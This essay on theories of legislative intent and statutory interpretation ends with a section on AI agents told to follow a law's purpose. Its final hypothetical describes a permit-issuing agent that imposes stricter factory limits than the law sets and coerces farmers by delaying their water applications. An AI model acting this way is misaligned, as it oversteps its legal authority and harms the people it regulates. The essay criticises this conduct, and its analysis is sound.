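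Ekins starts from this kind of cooperation. Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?* explains that, for him, legislating is a standing project that continues as members come and go. With each bill, members consider an open proposal, meaning a plan that they can all know about, along with the reasoning for it. New Rambler Review's *The Best of All Possible Congresses* quotes his description of legislative intent as "the plan that the bill sets out for the community". That intent is not the intent of the majority or any other group of members, so it excludes secret motives, however widely shared.

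If the bill's sponsor told the chamber that solvent was poisoning fish, the plan was presumably to control solvent that reaches fish, and the factory needs a licence. This answer goes beyond the statute's words, but it relies only on reasoning that was available to every member. The case would be harder if the stallers had argued publicly that licences would leave existing practices alone, because members would then have had two conflicting accounts of the plan.

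Ekins would ask what a reasonable sole legislator, attentive to context, would be likely to mean. Collins and Tan object that this imaginary person seems disconnected from the real legislature, and that Ekins does not make clear how the person reasons or how a judge could find out. His theory then comes close to objectified intent. Collins and Tan also doubt that all legislators share the standing intention to make law for the common good that he attributes to them. Ekins presents this as the central case of a legislature and accepts that real legislatures may depart from it, but judges have to interpret statutes that real legislatures pass.

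Bratman has since suggested a looser account, which Flanagan describes and criticises. A legislature follows procedural rules that many members support and others go along with, perhaps to keep their salaries or out of a sense of fair play, and whatever those rules produce functions as the legislature's intention. Flanagan objects that a member elected to defend the existing laws may have no reason to go along with a procedure that helps opponents repeal them. He also points out that old statutes remain in force after an election, even though most members may now want someone else to control the agenda. He therefore prefers to speak of a collective "will", which a legislature forms once and need not sustain, as a person might forgive someone. This helps to explain why a text is still law centuries later, but it is less useful to a judge who already knows that the licence law is valid and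 needs to know whether it covers the pit.

Ferejohn, by contrast, treats statutes as unfinished plans whose details a continuing legislature fills in as it learns more. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935 and revisited it in 1939, 1950, 1972 and 1983, each time, he argues, on the understanding that the country had made a long-term promise of income in retirement. When Republicans later proposed private accounts, both sides could argue about whether the accounts would keep that promise. A judge interpreting such a statute has decades of evidence about its aims, which the new licence law lacks, but has to let later legislatures help determine what an earlier one was trying to do.

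### The discursive dilemma

If a legislature is to have reasons of its own, those reasons should be consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied how a group can fail at this even when all its members succeed. Suppose a legislature is considering a complete ban on the solvent. Everyone agrees that it should pass the ban if, and only if, the solvent is harmful and the ban is enforceable. Three blocs of equal size disagree about the facts:

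| | Is it harmful? | Is a ban enforceable? | Ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, a majority accepts each of two premises, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Unlike a majority cycle, this can arise when every vote is a simple yes or no. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure for judging questions linked in this way can accept any consistent views that members hold, give all members equal weight, treat every question alike, and always produce complete and consistent group judgements.

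A group can restore consistency by voting on two of the questions and deducing the answer to the third:

| Questions put to a vote | Answers | What the group must conclude | Who is overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and enforceability | Yes, yes | It should ban the solvent | The two-thirds who oppose a ban |
| The ban and harm | No, yes | A ban is unenforceable | The two-thirds who think it enforceable |
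| The ban and enforceability | No, yes | The solvent is harmless | The two-thirds who think it harmful |

Each method overrules two-thirds of the members on one question, and whoever chooses the method decides which question that is. Agenda control can therefore determine a group's reasons as well as its laws. Members could instead notice the inconsistency and keep talking until some of them change their minds.

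Legislatures seldom need to do any of this, because the final vote is on a text and members can pass it without agreeing on why. They do sometimes enact a reason, as in the US Animal Welfare Act, which states the aim of ensuring humane care for animals used in research. But only 27 members wanted the licence law because it would cut pollution, and only 28 because it would not, so the bill might have failed if the chamber had needed a majority for a reason before passing it.

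### A legislature with its own point of view

Collins and Tan argue that procedures can give a legislature reasons even if its members never vote on those reasons. In Australia's lower house, a bill comes with a memorandum explaining the reasons for it, and a minister then speaks in support of it. Collins and Tan treat the memorandum and speech as parts of the legislature's "rational point of view", along with committee reports, the enacted text, other statutes and generally known facts. Members' diaries are not part of it because they play no role in the procedures.

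This account requires members only to play their parts in the procedure, so it can deal with the possibility that nobody in the legislature considered the question, which Jotwell calls the "no mind" problem. If the memorandum said that licences would keep solvent out of drinking water, that was the legislature's purpose, even though most of the bill's supporters hoped the law would achieve nothing. The judge can then use knowledge of how water moves through soil to decide that the pit needs a licence.

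Collins and Tan compare the judge to someone acting for a friend who has said only that she intends "to be a philosopher". That person could buy her some books or enrol her for a doctorate. If she has also said that she wants to talk with academic philosophers, the doctorate is the better choice, even if she has never mentioned one. The friend decides what she intends, but the person acting for her has to judge what will achieve it.

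This answer relies on documents that members did not enact. Courts also supply some of the consistency. When two statutes appear to conflict, judges look for a reading that satisfies both and, if they can't find one, let the later statute prevail. Collins and Tan trace these doctrines to the legislature's commitment to reasoned law, but judges do the reconciling. Collins and Tan also accept that contradictions between committee reports may leave the legislature's intent indeterminate. That seems a greater danger in Congress, where no minister speaks for a government that controls the bill.

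### Doerfler's useful fiction

Doerfler argues that Congress almost never has an intent beyond enacting its text, because it lacks a corporation's structure for delegating decisions. A general counsel can decide for a company because its members have accepted that the counsel controls legal strategy. Solan thinks members of Congress similarly leave the details of a bill to its drafters. Doerfler agrees that they leave the writing to others, but denies that they have agreed to be bound by what the writers meant.

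Doerfler points out that members often make speeches rejecting a committee's or sponsor's reading of a bill. In 2013 Senator Mike Lee complained that the Senate was debating a gun bill whose wording no senator had seen. Doerfler thinks this complaint makes sense only if members vote on the words rather than on a deal behind them. Amendments create a further problem, because an amendment can change the meaning of sections that a committee wrote even if its author and the committee never coordinated their aims. Similarly, if a film studio hires a second writer to change the ending of a screenplay, the new ending affects how audiences understand the opening scenes.

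Congress can commit itself to some meanings in advance. The Dictionary Act, for example, provides that "person" normally includes companies. But Doerfler finds far too few such commitments to support all the intentions courts attribute to Congress. His argument depends on how Congress works, so it should have less force in a parliament whose members generally accept a minister's account of a bill.

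Doerfler thinks nobody can understand a statute without attributing some aim to its author, so he wants judges to keep talking about intent. He recommends that they pretend, as a useful fiction, that a single, generic author wrote the statute. When children play cops and robbers, "Mary has a gun" is literally false, but within the game it can be right if Mary is holding a twig and wrong if her hands are empty. Similarly, a claim about legislative intent is apt if a reader would make it about someone known only to have written this text in this context.

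Doerfler calls this a refinement of objectified intent. He avoids imagining a "reasonable legislator", because deciding what is reasonable might require political judgements. For the licence law, his approach probably gives the same answer as objectified intent. Someone who wrote that law presumably wanted less solvent in rivers, so the factory needs a licence. Although the author is fictional, the text and context limit what a judge can say about her.

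Doerfler differs from many other writers on what the context includes. A statute addresses citizens as well as officials, so he counts only information that would be salient to both the public and Congress. He accuses courts and scholars of "eavesdropping" on conversations between legislators. He argues that judges who look beyond formally adopted materials at all should find it hard to exclude press coverage and public speeches, which most Americans are far more likely to notice than a committee report. This conflicts with McNollgast's advice to rely on statements that other legislators had reason to trust. If newspapers had widely reported that the licence law would not affect waste pits, a judge following Doerfler might give those reports more weight than a committee report saying the opposite.

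Burrows gives a reason to resist this conclusion. The disputes that reach court are usually difficult, and he thinks it unrealistic for judges to put themselves in the position of an ordinary citizen and ignore useful secondary material. He would let judges consult the explanatory notes that civil servants write for British statutes and give the notes whatever weight they deserve. That seems fair to a company whose lawyers can read the notes before it digs a pit at its factory. It is harder to defend for a rule that people must follow without legal advice, such as a ban on vehicles in a park.

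## What textualists and purposivists conclude

Doerfler and Burrows disagree about which documents a judge should read alongside a statute. American textualists and purposivists have argued about the same question since the 1980s, mostly over committee reports. Both schools start out sceptical about legislative intent in hard cases but reach different conclusions.

### From agenda control to the enacted terms

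Frank Easterbrook brought social choice theory into the debate with "Statutes' Domains", an article he wrote in 1983, before he became a judge. *Statutes' Domains and Judges' Prerogatives* describes it as a foundation of both textualism and the public choice approach to statutes. Public choice uses economists' methods to study how politicians, voters and lobbyists behave. As Easterbrook and later John Manning developed it, the argument has five steps:

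1. What a legislature enacts depends on who controlled the agenda and what members traded, as well as on what members wanted.
2. The record seldom reveals all of this, so judges who predict how the legislature would have settled an open question are making "wild guesses".
3. Wording that looks odd or incomplete may have been the price of somebody's support.
4. A judge who extends or repairs the wording may take away what that person bargained for.
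5. Judges should therefore enforce the terms that passed and add nothing to them.

A statute's "domain" is the range of questions it governs. Easterbrook wanted courts to apply a statute only to questions the legislature had expressly resolved, unless the statute clearly told them to develop the law themselves. On other questions, he thought they should hold that the statute does not apply and look to another source, such as an agency, the common law or a private contract.

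Stopping there can favor one party to a bargain over another, since too narrow a reading of the hospital provision would cheat Eli. Easterbrook (1994), in *Text, History, and Structure in Statutory Interpretation*, gives a separate reason for restraint. Each Congress has a limited term, and time is its scarcest resource. A judge who imagines how a past Congress would have answered a new question lets it keep legislating after its term has ended.

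Easterbrook wants judges to read words in context. He calls a dictionary "a museum of words" and accepts that the problems lawmakers were addressing can help show what their words meant. But he objects when judges treat intent as the real law and the text as mere evidence of it. Committee reports are full of goals and values, so a judge who relies on them tends to replace a precise rule with the broader aim behind it.

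### Why a law may stop short of its goal

Suppose the solvent law requires a licence only for factories that discharge more than 1,000 litres a day. It passes 55–45, and ten of its supporters have small factories in their districts and would have voted against anything stricter. A factory now discharges 990 litres a day. Requiring it to get a licence would help the river, but it would also impose a stricter rule than those ten members would have accepted. If they had expected this, the bill would have failed 45–55.

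Weak enforcement can be part of a bargain too. When a statute creates a duty without letting private citizens sue over it, Easterbrook argues, the missing right may be what persuaded opponents to accept the duty. A judge who adds a right to sue so that more people will obey may therefore undo the bargain. He compares a law to a vector, whose direction is the law's goal and whose length is how far the law pursues it.

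The Supreme Court made this argument in *Dimension Financial* (1986), after the Federal Reserve tried to regulate firms that did much of what banks do but fell outside a statute's definition of a bank. The Court warned that even when members of Congress are united against some evil, they may disagree sharply about how to fight it, so the final wording may reflect "hard-fought compromises".

The best-known statement of this point comes from *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987). A law required at least two extra years in prison for anyone who committed a crime while on release in another case. An appeals court held that judges could no longer suspend such a sentence, although an older statute let them. The Supreme Court reversed, saying that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs" and that judges frustrate legislative intent if they assume that whatever serves a statute's main goal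 must be the law.

The court in *Rodriguez* therefore defended statutory limits by appealing to legislative intent. A purposivist can accept the decision, because the ten members' wish to spare small factories was a purpose too. The decision is also less useful when the limit is unclear. If a factory discharges 600 litres through each of two pipes, a judge cannot decide whether the threshold applies to each pipe or to the whole factory just by knowing that laws have limits.

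Textualists go further than *Rodriguez* when they defend wording that looks like a mistake. Manning (2006), in *Justice Scalia and the Legislative Process*, accepts that when one person says something at odds with an obvious aim, listeners can reasonably assume a slip of the tongue. He argues that Congress is different because odd wording may be a compromise between opponents. Political minorities that can stop a bill at a veto gate can also insist on concessions.

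Selby (2016), in *Must Courts Respect Hidden Legislative Bargains?*, objects that textualists treat the possibility of a bargain as enough reason to enforce a clause as written. They say a court can never know whether a provision came from a compromise or whether the bill would have passed without it, so they presume a compromise. But if a judge thinks a strange clause has a 5% chance of recording a bargain and a 95% chance of being a drafting error, enforcing it to protect the possible bargain means enforcing an error in 19 of 20 such cases.

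Manning's best answer is that if judges correct clear wording whenever they suspect a mistake, a minority with an unusual demand cannot rely on the wording of future bills to protect it. This is a real problem, but its seriousness depends on how often minorities make demands that look like mistakes and leave no other evidence.

### Whether the argument also undermines the text

If agenda control makes intent arbitrary, it seems to make the text arbitrary too. If the setter in the example from Ali and colleagues gets her favourite policy enacted, the statute contains her words as well as her purpose. A textualist who dismisses her purpose because she controlled the agenda appears to have no better reason to obey her words.

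Textualists reply, as Waldron does, that the text has authority because it went through the required procedure. Easterbrook tests this with a case in which nobody doubted what Congress wanted. Congress had repealed price controls on oil, and members of both parties said the market should take over. Puerto Rico then introduced its own controls. A court of appeals held that Congress's preference for the market overrode them, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Isla Petroleum* (1988), because Congress had not enacted that preference.

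The Court took the same view of guesses about what Congress would have done. In *West Virginia University Hospitals v. Casey* (1991), a hospital that had won a civil rights suit wanted the losing side to pay for its expert witnesses as well as its lawyers, and was confident that Congress would have agreed if asked. According to Easterbrook, the justices considered such predictions illegitimate, whether or not this one was accurate. Later that year Congress allowed expert fees in job-discrimination cases, but not in suits like the hospital's.

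The reply answers the objection, but it makes social choice theory almost unnecessary. If only enacted words bind, an unenacted intent would have no force even in a legislature with no majority cycles and no agenda setter. The theory then supports only the argument's second step, the claim that judges guess badly.

The procedure that makes a statute's words binding also doesn't settle how judges should read them. Textualists look for objectified intent, but purposivists can say that Congress enacted the same words expecting courts to read them in light of their purpose. Textualist judges also sometimes depart from literal meaning. Nelson uses an example from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, in which a statute lets the lord of a manor judge "all" cases arising there. Blackstone thought this excluded the lord's own disputes, because nobody should be a judge in his own cause.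 Nelson suspects that many textualists would agree, relying on a settled rule for inferring exceptions. Such rules partly reflect guesses about what legislators would have wanted.

### Intent that exists but stays hidden

In the *Virginia Law Review* in 2005, Nelson found a tension in Manning's position. Manning seemed to say both that Congress has no intentions beyond enacting its text and that textualism is the best way to protect its unknowable bargains. If Congress has no further intentions, there is no bargain to protect. Nelson resolved the tension by arguing that textualism needs to claim only that judges can seldom discover collective intentions, not that none exist.

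In his example, three equal groups in each chamber want to spend a pot of money on different programmes, and their rankings form a majority cycle. Congress finally gives half the money to programme A and a quarter each to B and C. A different agenda might have produced a different division, but every member can understand this one in the same way.

Nelson then argues that someone who cares about hidden intentions might choose textualism because it matches them more often. He imagines a barrel of 60 red and 40 yellow marbles. A blindfolded person draws one, guesses its colour, puts it back and repeats this a hundred times. Someone who always guesses red will be right 60% of the time on average. Guessing red 60 times and yellow 40 times seems more sensitive to the facts, but those guesses will be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). In the same way, a simple rule about ordinary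 meaning might match intent more often than a case-by-case search for it.

This result assumes that the blindfold hides the marbles completely. If the person could glimpse each marble and identify either colour correctly 70% of the time, trusting the glimpse would beat always guessing red. Legislative history could provide such a glimpse, particularly when a floor manager would have suffered for misleading colleagues. Voting theory cannot establish whether it is accurate enough, because that is a question about evidence.

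Farber and Frickey take a moderate view of this kind in *Law and Public Choice* (1991). They reviewed the formal models and the research on interest groups, and concluded that legislators respond to ideology and constituents' wishes as well as to lobbying. In their view, judges should take deals seriously without presuming that every statute is one, and can weigh legislative history instead of discarding it.

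Textualists also hope that ignoring committee reports will reduce the power of the staff and lobbyists who help write them. Farber and Frickey agreed that congressional staff exceed their proper role, but thought that defining that role was mainly up to Congress. Bell (2000), in *R-E-S-P-E-C-T*, adds that textualist judges usually defer to Congress about its own procedures, so it is odd for them to use interpretation to discipline it.

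### Reasonable legislators and public reasons

Purposivism in its strongest form does not depend on what anyone in Congress was thinking. Manning points out that Hart and Sacks never offered their presumption of reasonable legislators as a way to discover what legislators actually thought. They believed there was an "overwhelming probability" that the legislature had given no thought to a hard case. They also asked how a court could reconstruct the answer the legislature would have given, and whether judges were supposed to weigh the strength of the pressure groups of the time.

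Radin's doubts and Arrow's theorem leave the presumption intact because it is a rule about how courts should treat a legislature. The rule rests on the idea that Congress makes laws to carry out policies. A judge who knows the policy can often choose sensibly between two meanings the words allow. Hart and Sacks also let judges narrow a word's meaning when the context called for it, but warned against giving words a meaning they could not bear.

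A judge who looks for a reasonable purpose may overlook the ten members with small factories. Justice Stephen Breyer treats "the 'why' question" as the main one in interpretation, asking why Congress would have wanted the result a textualist reading produces. A review in The Dispatch objects that a judge who can't think of a good answer may simply have a narrow view of politics, because majorities reach an agreed text through bargaining. A careful purposivist can allow for this by presuming that reasonable people compromise, then asking whether the limit in question looks like a compromise anyone would have wanted.

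Bernard Bell gives a different reason to consult the record. *Legislative History Without Legislative Intent* (Bell 1999) accepts that shared intent is rare and that legislative history is poor evidence of it, but argues that some of that history matters because it is the legislature's public explanation of the law. *The Public Justification Approach to Statutory Interpretation* (Bell 2000) compares such an explanation to a promise, which binds the speaker even if they secretly never meant to keep it. Legislatures act on behalf of citizens, so they owe citizens reasons and must not mislead them.

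Bell illustrates this with a park of his own. After cars and motorcycles hit pedestrians on the park's roads, a city council bans "motor vehicles". The committee's report and its chair discuss only these accidents. Two other supporters say the ban will remove a jeep that serves as a war monument, and two more say it will cover motor boats. The majority leader later swears that ten members kept quiet about boats because they feared losing a vote to exempt them. Bell thinks the three methods would lead to these results:

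| Method | Main evidence | Jeep monument | Motor boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textualist | Dictionary meaning of "motor vehicle" | Must go | Allowed |
| Intentionalist | Everything members said, perhaps including the sworn statement | May stay | Banned |
| Public justification | The text, the committee's report and its chair's remarks | May stay | Allowed |

The first row is a little unfair to textualists, who could reply that a reasonable reader would not take a rule about vehicles to cover a monument. But Bell's method has a clear advantage over the one in the second row. It excludes the sworn statement and the scattered speeches, so members cannot change the law with remarks that the institution never adopted as its explanation.

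Textualists answer that members vote on the text alone. Bell replies that members also have a duty to consider the official explanation, and that courts can treat a vote as approving both. A 1989 bankruptcy case that Easterbrook helped to decide is a hard test of Bell's view. The statute barred people with pending cases from switching to a new procedure that Congress had created, but the conference report described in detail how they could switch. Easterbrook's court followed the statute. Someone who had relied on the report could fairly complain that Congress had misled him, but ruling for him would have misled anyone who had relied on the statute. Bell's approach is more convincing when an explanation clarifies unclear words than when it contradicts clear ones.

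Staszewski, in *Statutory Interpretation as Contestatory Democracy* (2013), questions the assumption that a judge is simply the legislature's agent. Elections give the public as a whole some control over the laws, but they may do little for people in a minority. Drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit, he argues that courts give individuals a place to challenge how officials use a statute. Congress remains the author, and courts act more like editors who demand reasons. This gives courts a reason to consider more than the statute's text, but it also gives them more power over policy.

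### King v. Burwell

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered tax credits to people who bought health insurance through an exchange "established by the State". An exchange is a marketplace for insurance, and 34 states had left the federal government to run theirs. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Supreme Court had to decide whether people in those states were eligible for the credits.

A textualist can make a good case that people who bought insurance on a federal exchange could not receive the tax credits. The Affordable Care Act refers to an exchange "established by the State", and Congress may have meant the credits to reward states for setting up their own exchanges. The same Act threatened states with the loss of federal money if they refused to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. A legislator whose vote mattered may have insisted on the condition. The D.C.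 Circuit had adopted this reading in a related case, *Halbig v. Burwell* (2014), observing that legislation often involves "compromises that courts must respect".

The case for the credits starts with how the Act was meant to work. It required insurers to accept everyone, including people who were already ill. To stop healthy people from waiting until they needed treatment to buy insurance, it required most people to have it and used the credits to make it affordable. Without the credits, many people would have been exempt from the requirement because insurance cost too much. Healthy customers would have left, raising prices and causing more customers to leave. The Court cited a study predicting that premiums would rise by 47% and enrolment would fall by 70%. The Act also required the federal government to set up "such Exchange" where a state did not, which suggests that the federal exchange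 was meant to stand in for the state's.

The Court allowed the credits by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the Act's structure and its aim of improving insurance markets. Justice Scalia dissented because he thought the Act's words were too clear to permit that result.

Selby reports that there was no direct evidence that any lawmaker wanted to deny the credits in these states. The New York Times interviewed more than two dozen Democrats and Republicans who had worked on the law, and their accounts pointed to a drafting error. The interviews took place five years after the vote, when the Act was in danger, so a judge should not rely on them heavily. But the theory that Congress was rewarding states also has a problem, because a reward can influence states only if they hear about it, and it would have been strange for Congress to keep quiet about a condition that could wreck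 the Act's markets.

The way the Act passed could also support either side. Textualists cite the complexity of lawmaking as a reason to leave odd wording alone, because the wording may conceal a deal. Roberts cited that complexity as a reason to expect careless wording, noting that Congress had written key parts of the Act behind closed doors and had used a budget procedure that limited debate and amendment. His inference is the better one here because there is no trace of a bargain that would explain the words, while the rest of the statute shows in detail what the credits were for.

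### Purpose and legislative history in 2025 and 2026

Most Supreme Court justices now begin and end their analysis with the text, and *King* did not turn the Court back towards purposivism. *Textualism's Defining Moment* argues, however, that the justices are divided over how to read the text and that textual evidence does not constrain their results. Decisions from 2025 and 2026 fit that description.

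Medicare, the health programme mainly for older people, pays hospitals extra for treating poor patients. In *Advocate Christ Medical Center v. Kennedy* (2025), hospitals wanted a broader count of these patients. The formula counted patients "entitled" to a welfare benefit, and the Court held by seven votes to two that this meant only patients eligible for a cash payment in the month they were in hospital. Justice Jackson argued in dissent that this reading defeated the goal of supporting hospitals that treat the poor. The majority, reasoning as the Court had in *Rodriguez*, would not let the goal override the formula.

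The quarrel became more open in *Stanley v. City of Sanford* (2025). A retired firefighter claimed that a cut to her health benefits discriminated against disabled people. The Court held that the relevant part of the Americans with Disabilities Act protects people who hold or want a job, and she no longer did either. Jackson relied on the Act's purpose and history. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, suggested that Jackson had turned to them because the text would not give her the result she wanted. Jackson replied that "pure textualism" was itself "incessantly malleable", because judges can present their own preferences as the meaning of ambiguous words.

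In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held by six votes to three that a 1977 statute letting the president "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let him impose tariffs. In the majority, Chief Justice Roberts and two others relied partly on the major questions doctrine, while Justice Kagan and two others thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Justice Jackson wrote separately to draw on the committee reports, which she thought showed what Congress wanted the power to be used for.

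Purposivists may have an argument that appeals to justices who value founding-era practice. Popkin (2025) points to an article by the legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash, who argues that courts of that period cared more about avoiding "inconvenience" in reading statutes than an early opinion by Chief Justice Marshall implies. If Prakash is right, a judge who asks whether a reading would produce bad results follows a practice as old as the constitutional procedure on which textualists rely.

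## AI systems told to follow a law's purpose

The justices argue about text and purpose one case at a time, but designers of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, may have to settle the question in advance. An agent that issues permits for a government office would interpret statutes many times a day, usually with no judge or lawyer watching.

### Proposals for AI that follows the law

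O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing agents that obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and break the law whenever they expect to get away with it. They call their account "only a first step" and don't insist that agents obey every law perfectly. They think the case is strongest for agents that do the work of government officials.

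Some advocates of having AI systems follow a law's purpose prefer law to values that a company picks, mainly because law has more legitimacy. They quote Justice Gorsuch, who wrote in a 2019 dissent that the American lawmaking process makes new laws "the product of widespread social consensus". Some provisions plainly don't fit that description. In November 2025, Congress let senators sue over their phone records, and a week later no House member voted to keep the provision. A statute that passes every veto gate has whatever authority the procedure gives it, but its supporters need not agree on what each part is for.

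O'Keefe and colleagues touch on the problem only in a footnote to this argument. They quote John Nay, who also writes on law and AI and concedes that law reflects the "path-dependent structure of political power" and does not perfectly aggregate human values. Nay still considers law the most democratic record of a society's values. His concession does not undermine the authority of statutes, but it is a reason not to build an agent that treats each statute as evidence of one shared aim.

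*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to apply law to AI, including making systems comply with legal rules, using lawyers' methods to interpret other instructions, and borrowing legal structures such as the duties an employee owes an employer. It lists the choice between textualism and purposivism and the choice of which country's law to apply as design decisions, and deliberately avoids taking sides between theories of law. The paper accepts that law is ambiguous, inconsistent and contested, but does not address the objection that a legislature may have no single intent.

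They do want AI systems to obey the spirit of the law as well as its letter. They suggest, among other things, giving systems what the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view", which means accepting the law as a standard for one's own conduct and not merely avoiding punishment. That might stop an agent from hunting for loopholes, but the agent still would not know which faction's aim is the spirit of a compromise. It could sincerely accept a statute and enforce only the half of the bargain it had noticed.

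They value legal rules partly because lawmaking balances competing interests. An agent that pursues one of those interests as far as it can will therefore destroy some of what made the law worth following, though they don't draw this conclusion.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2025) compares AI models to judges, since both have to apply general language to cases nobody foresaw. He borrows Dworkin's idea that an interpretation must fit past decisions and show them in their best moral light. He also borrows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept an outcome, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper principle.

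Sunstein's idea suits statutes well because it doesn't require a single intent. The reformers and stallers who passed the solvent law agreed on licences without agreeing on what licences would achieve. Caputo suggests that developers ask members of the public to choose principles and then judge sample cases. Where people who chose different principles favour the same outcome, a model could treat that outcome as settled. But this method helps least where the factions want different outcomes, and whoever picks the sample cases has some of an agenda setter's power.

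Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records discussions among more than forty scholars in Cambridge. It asks whether a law-following AI should be a textualist or a purposivist, and how it should handle laws that divide benefits between groups such as consumers and corporations. Applying the designers' answer on a large scale is a political choice, even if the designers regard it as a technical setting.

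### Rules that developers write

AI companies already publish rules for their models. Kolt and colleagues report that OpenAI's Model Spec requires models to comply with applicable laws and ranks its own rules in a "chain of command". Anthropic's original 2023 constitution for its model Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. It gave little guidance on what to do when its principles conflicted, a gap that Anthropic tried to fill in its 2026 revision. An instruction to comply with the law doesn't by itself settle how a model should read a statute whose supporters disagreed.

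The objection about collective intent is weaker against a company's own rules, because a company can authorise someone to say what a rule means and can rewrite it the same day. Kolt and colleagues imagine a model whose standing instructions include "respect privacy", and a user who asks it to work out from public information who runs some anonymous accounts. Kolt and colleagues suggest that the model look at similar past cases and ask what the privacy instruction was for. This is reasonable when one business wrote the instruction and can answer questions about it, but the same approach may not find a single purpose behind a statute.

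Some developers' rules have many authors, though. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 American adults proposed principles for an Anthropic model and voted on them. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. One proposal asked for AI that accepts people of every race and religion, while another asked developers not to train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The organisers filtered out many such conflicts, but some remained.

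He and colleagues add that the exercise left nothing like a legislative history to help a model resolve them. Caputo objects that principles chosen by a majority will govern the model even when people who rejected them are using it. Voting on statements one at a time also risks a discursive dilemma, in which the winning statements contradict each other.

### A test of how models interpret rules

He and colleagues then tested how consistently models apply rules of this kind. They reworded 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as commands. They then drew 5,000 conversations from a collection of real exchanges between people and a chatbot, and asked five openly available language models whether the chatbot's responses complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For two of those rules, one about wanting only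 humanity's benefit and one about equal rights, there was disagreement in more than 85% of the conversations.

Without guidance, all five models also leaned towards broad readings overall. He and colleagues told the models to read each rule narrowly, which they compare to textualism, and then broadly, which they compare to purposivism. Where the two readings gave opposite verdicts, they checked which one matched the model's unguided verdict. The lean was strongest for rules about existential risk and about life and liberty, while most models read a rule against toxicity and racism narrowly. If models treat statutes the same way, an agent with no instructions about interpretation will behave more like a purposivist, but that is only a guess because statutes are usually much more detailed than these rules.

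He and colleagues then tried two ways to reduce the disagreement. In one, they left the rules alone and gave all five models the same interpretive instruction. They tested twelve instructions on the five rules that had divided the models most. These were the narrow and broad instructions and ten based on canons, the traditional rules of thumb for reading statutes. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction, but no single instruction worked for every rule. Many helped with a rule against making assumptions about users, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

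In the other, they changed the rules. One model applied the twelve instructions in turn, as if it were twelve interpreters, and another reworded five rules to reduce disagreement among the verdicts. The disagreement score runs from 0, when all twelve verdicts match, to 1. If one of the twelve verdicts differs from the rest, the score is about 0.41.

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | New wording | Score before | Score after |
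|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and similar rights | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect" | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
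| Long-term risks to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change of meaning in these five, but the first row still looks like a change. A chatbot that answers a question about pasta clearly obeys the new rule, because it does not promote torture. It is much less clear whether the chatbot "opposes" torture, as the old rule required, which may be why the interpreters disagreed. The rewording produced agreement by turning a duty to speak against cruelty into a duty not to speak in its favour. If two factions in a legislature had fought over that difference, an editor who made the same change would have given one of them what it wanted.

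He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a rule will match its maker's intent, and that ambiguous drafting can help people reach agreement. The five models were far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, which may make fewer mistakes. But capable human judges disagreed for years about the "strong inference" that the securities law of 1995 required, so better models won't necessarily agree when the wording leaves a choice open.

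Most of the evidence on how AI systems handle statutes measures their legal skill. According to the Lawfare report, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, and its o3 model earned several A+ grades in law school exams in 2025. A student can earn an A+ by arguing either side of a hard question, so these results don't show which reading of a statute a model would act on, or whether it would choose the same one twice. Kolt and colleagues say that few evaluations examine whether agents obey the law while doing other work, and they also want tests of how systems interpret rules.

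He and colleagues hope that panels of models could also test theories of interpretation from the 1980s and 1990s, including those of Eskridge and McNollgast. For example, researchers could add a committee report to the evidence and see how many verdicts change. That would measure how much the report influences readers, but it could not establish what the members who voted for the bill had agreed.

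### An agent that takes the purpose too far

An agent can go wrong by pursuing a law's purpose without its limits. In a hypothetical example, a legislature of 100 members votes 55–45 for a law "to reduce emissions" that requires industry to cut 40 units a year and exempts farms. The majority includes ten members from farming districts who insisted on the exemption and would have voted against any cut above 50 units.

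The government has an AI agent issue permits and tells it to serve the law's purpose. The agent takes "reduce emissions" as its objective and calculates that it can cut them by 80, with 60 from industry and 20 from farms. It writes stricter factory permits than the law requires. Since it can't regulate farm emissions directly, it holds up farmers' applications to draw river water until they promise to cut emissions.

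The agent has treated the law's purpose as if it specified an amount, when it gives only a direction. Members who wanted a cut of 20 and members who wanted 80 could all vote for a law "to reduce emissions". The figure of 40 and the exemption reflect what enough of them would accept for the law to pass. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Rodriguez* when it refused to assume that whatever serves a statute's aim must be the law.

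The agent also cannot claim to be giving the enacting coalition more of what it wanted. A bill requiring a cut of 80 would have lost 45–55, leaving no required cut at all. The agent is using votes that members cast for 40 to impose a cut of 80, which they would have defeated.

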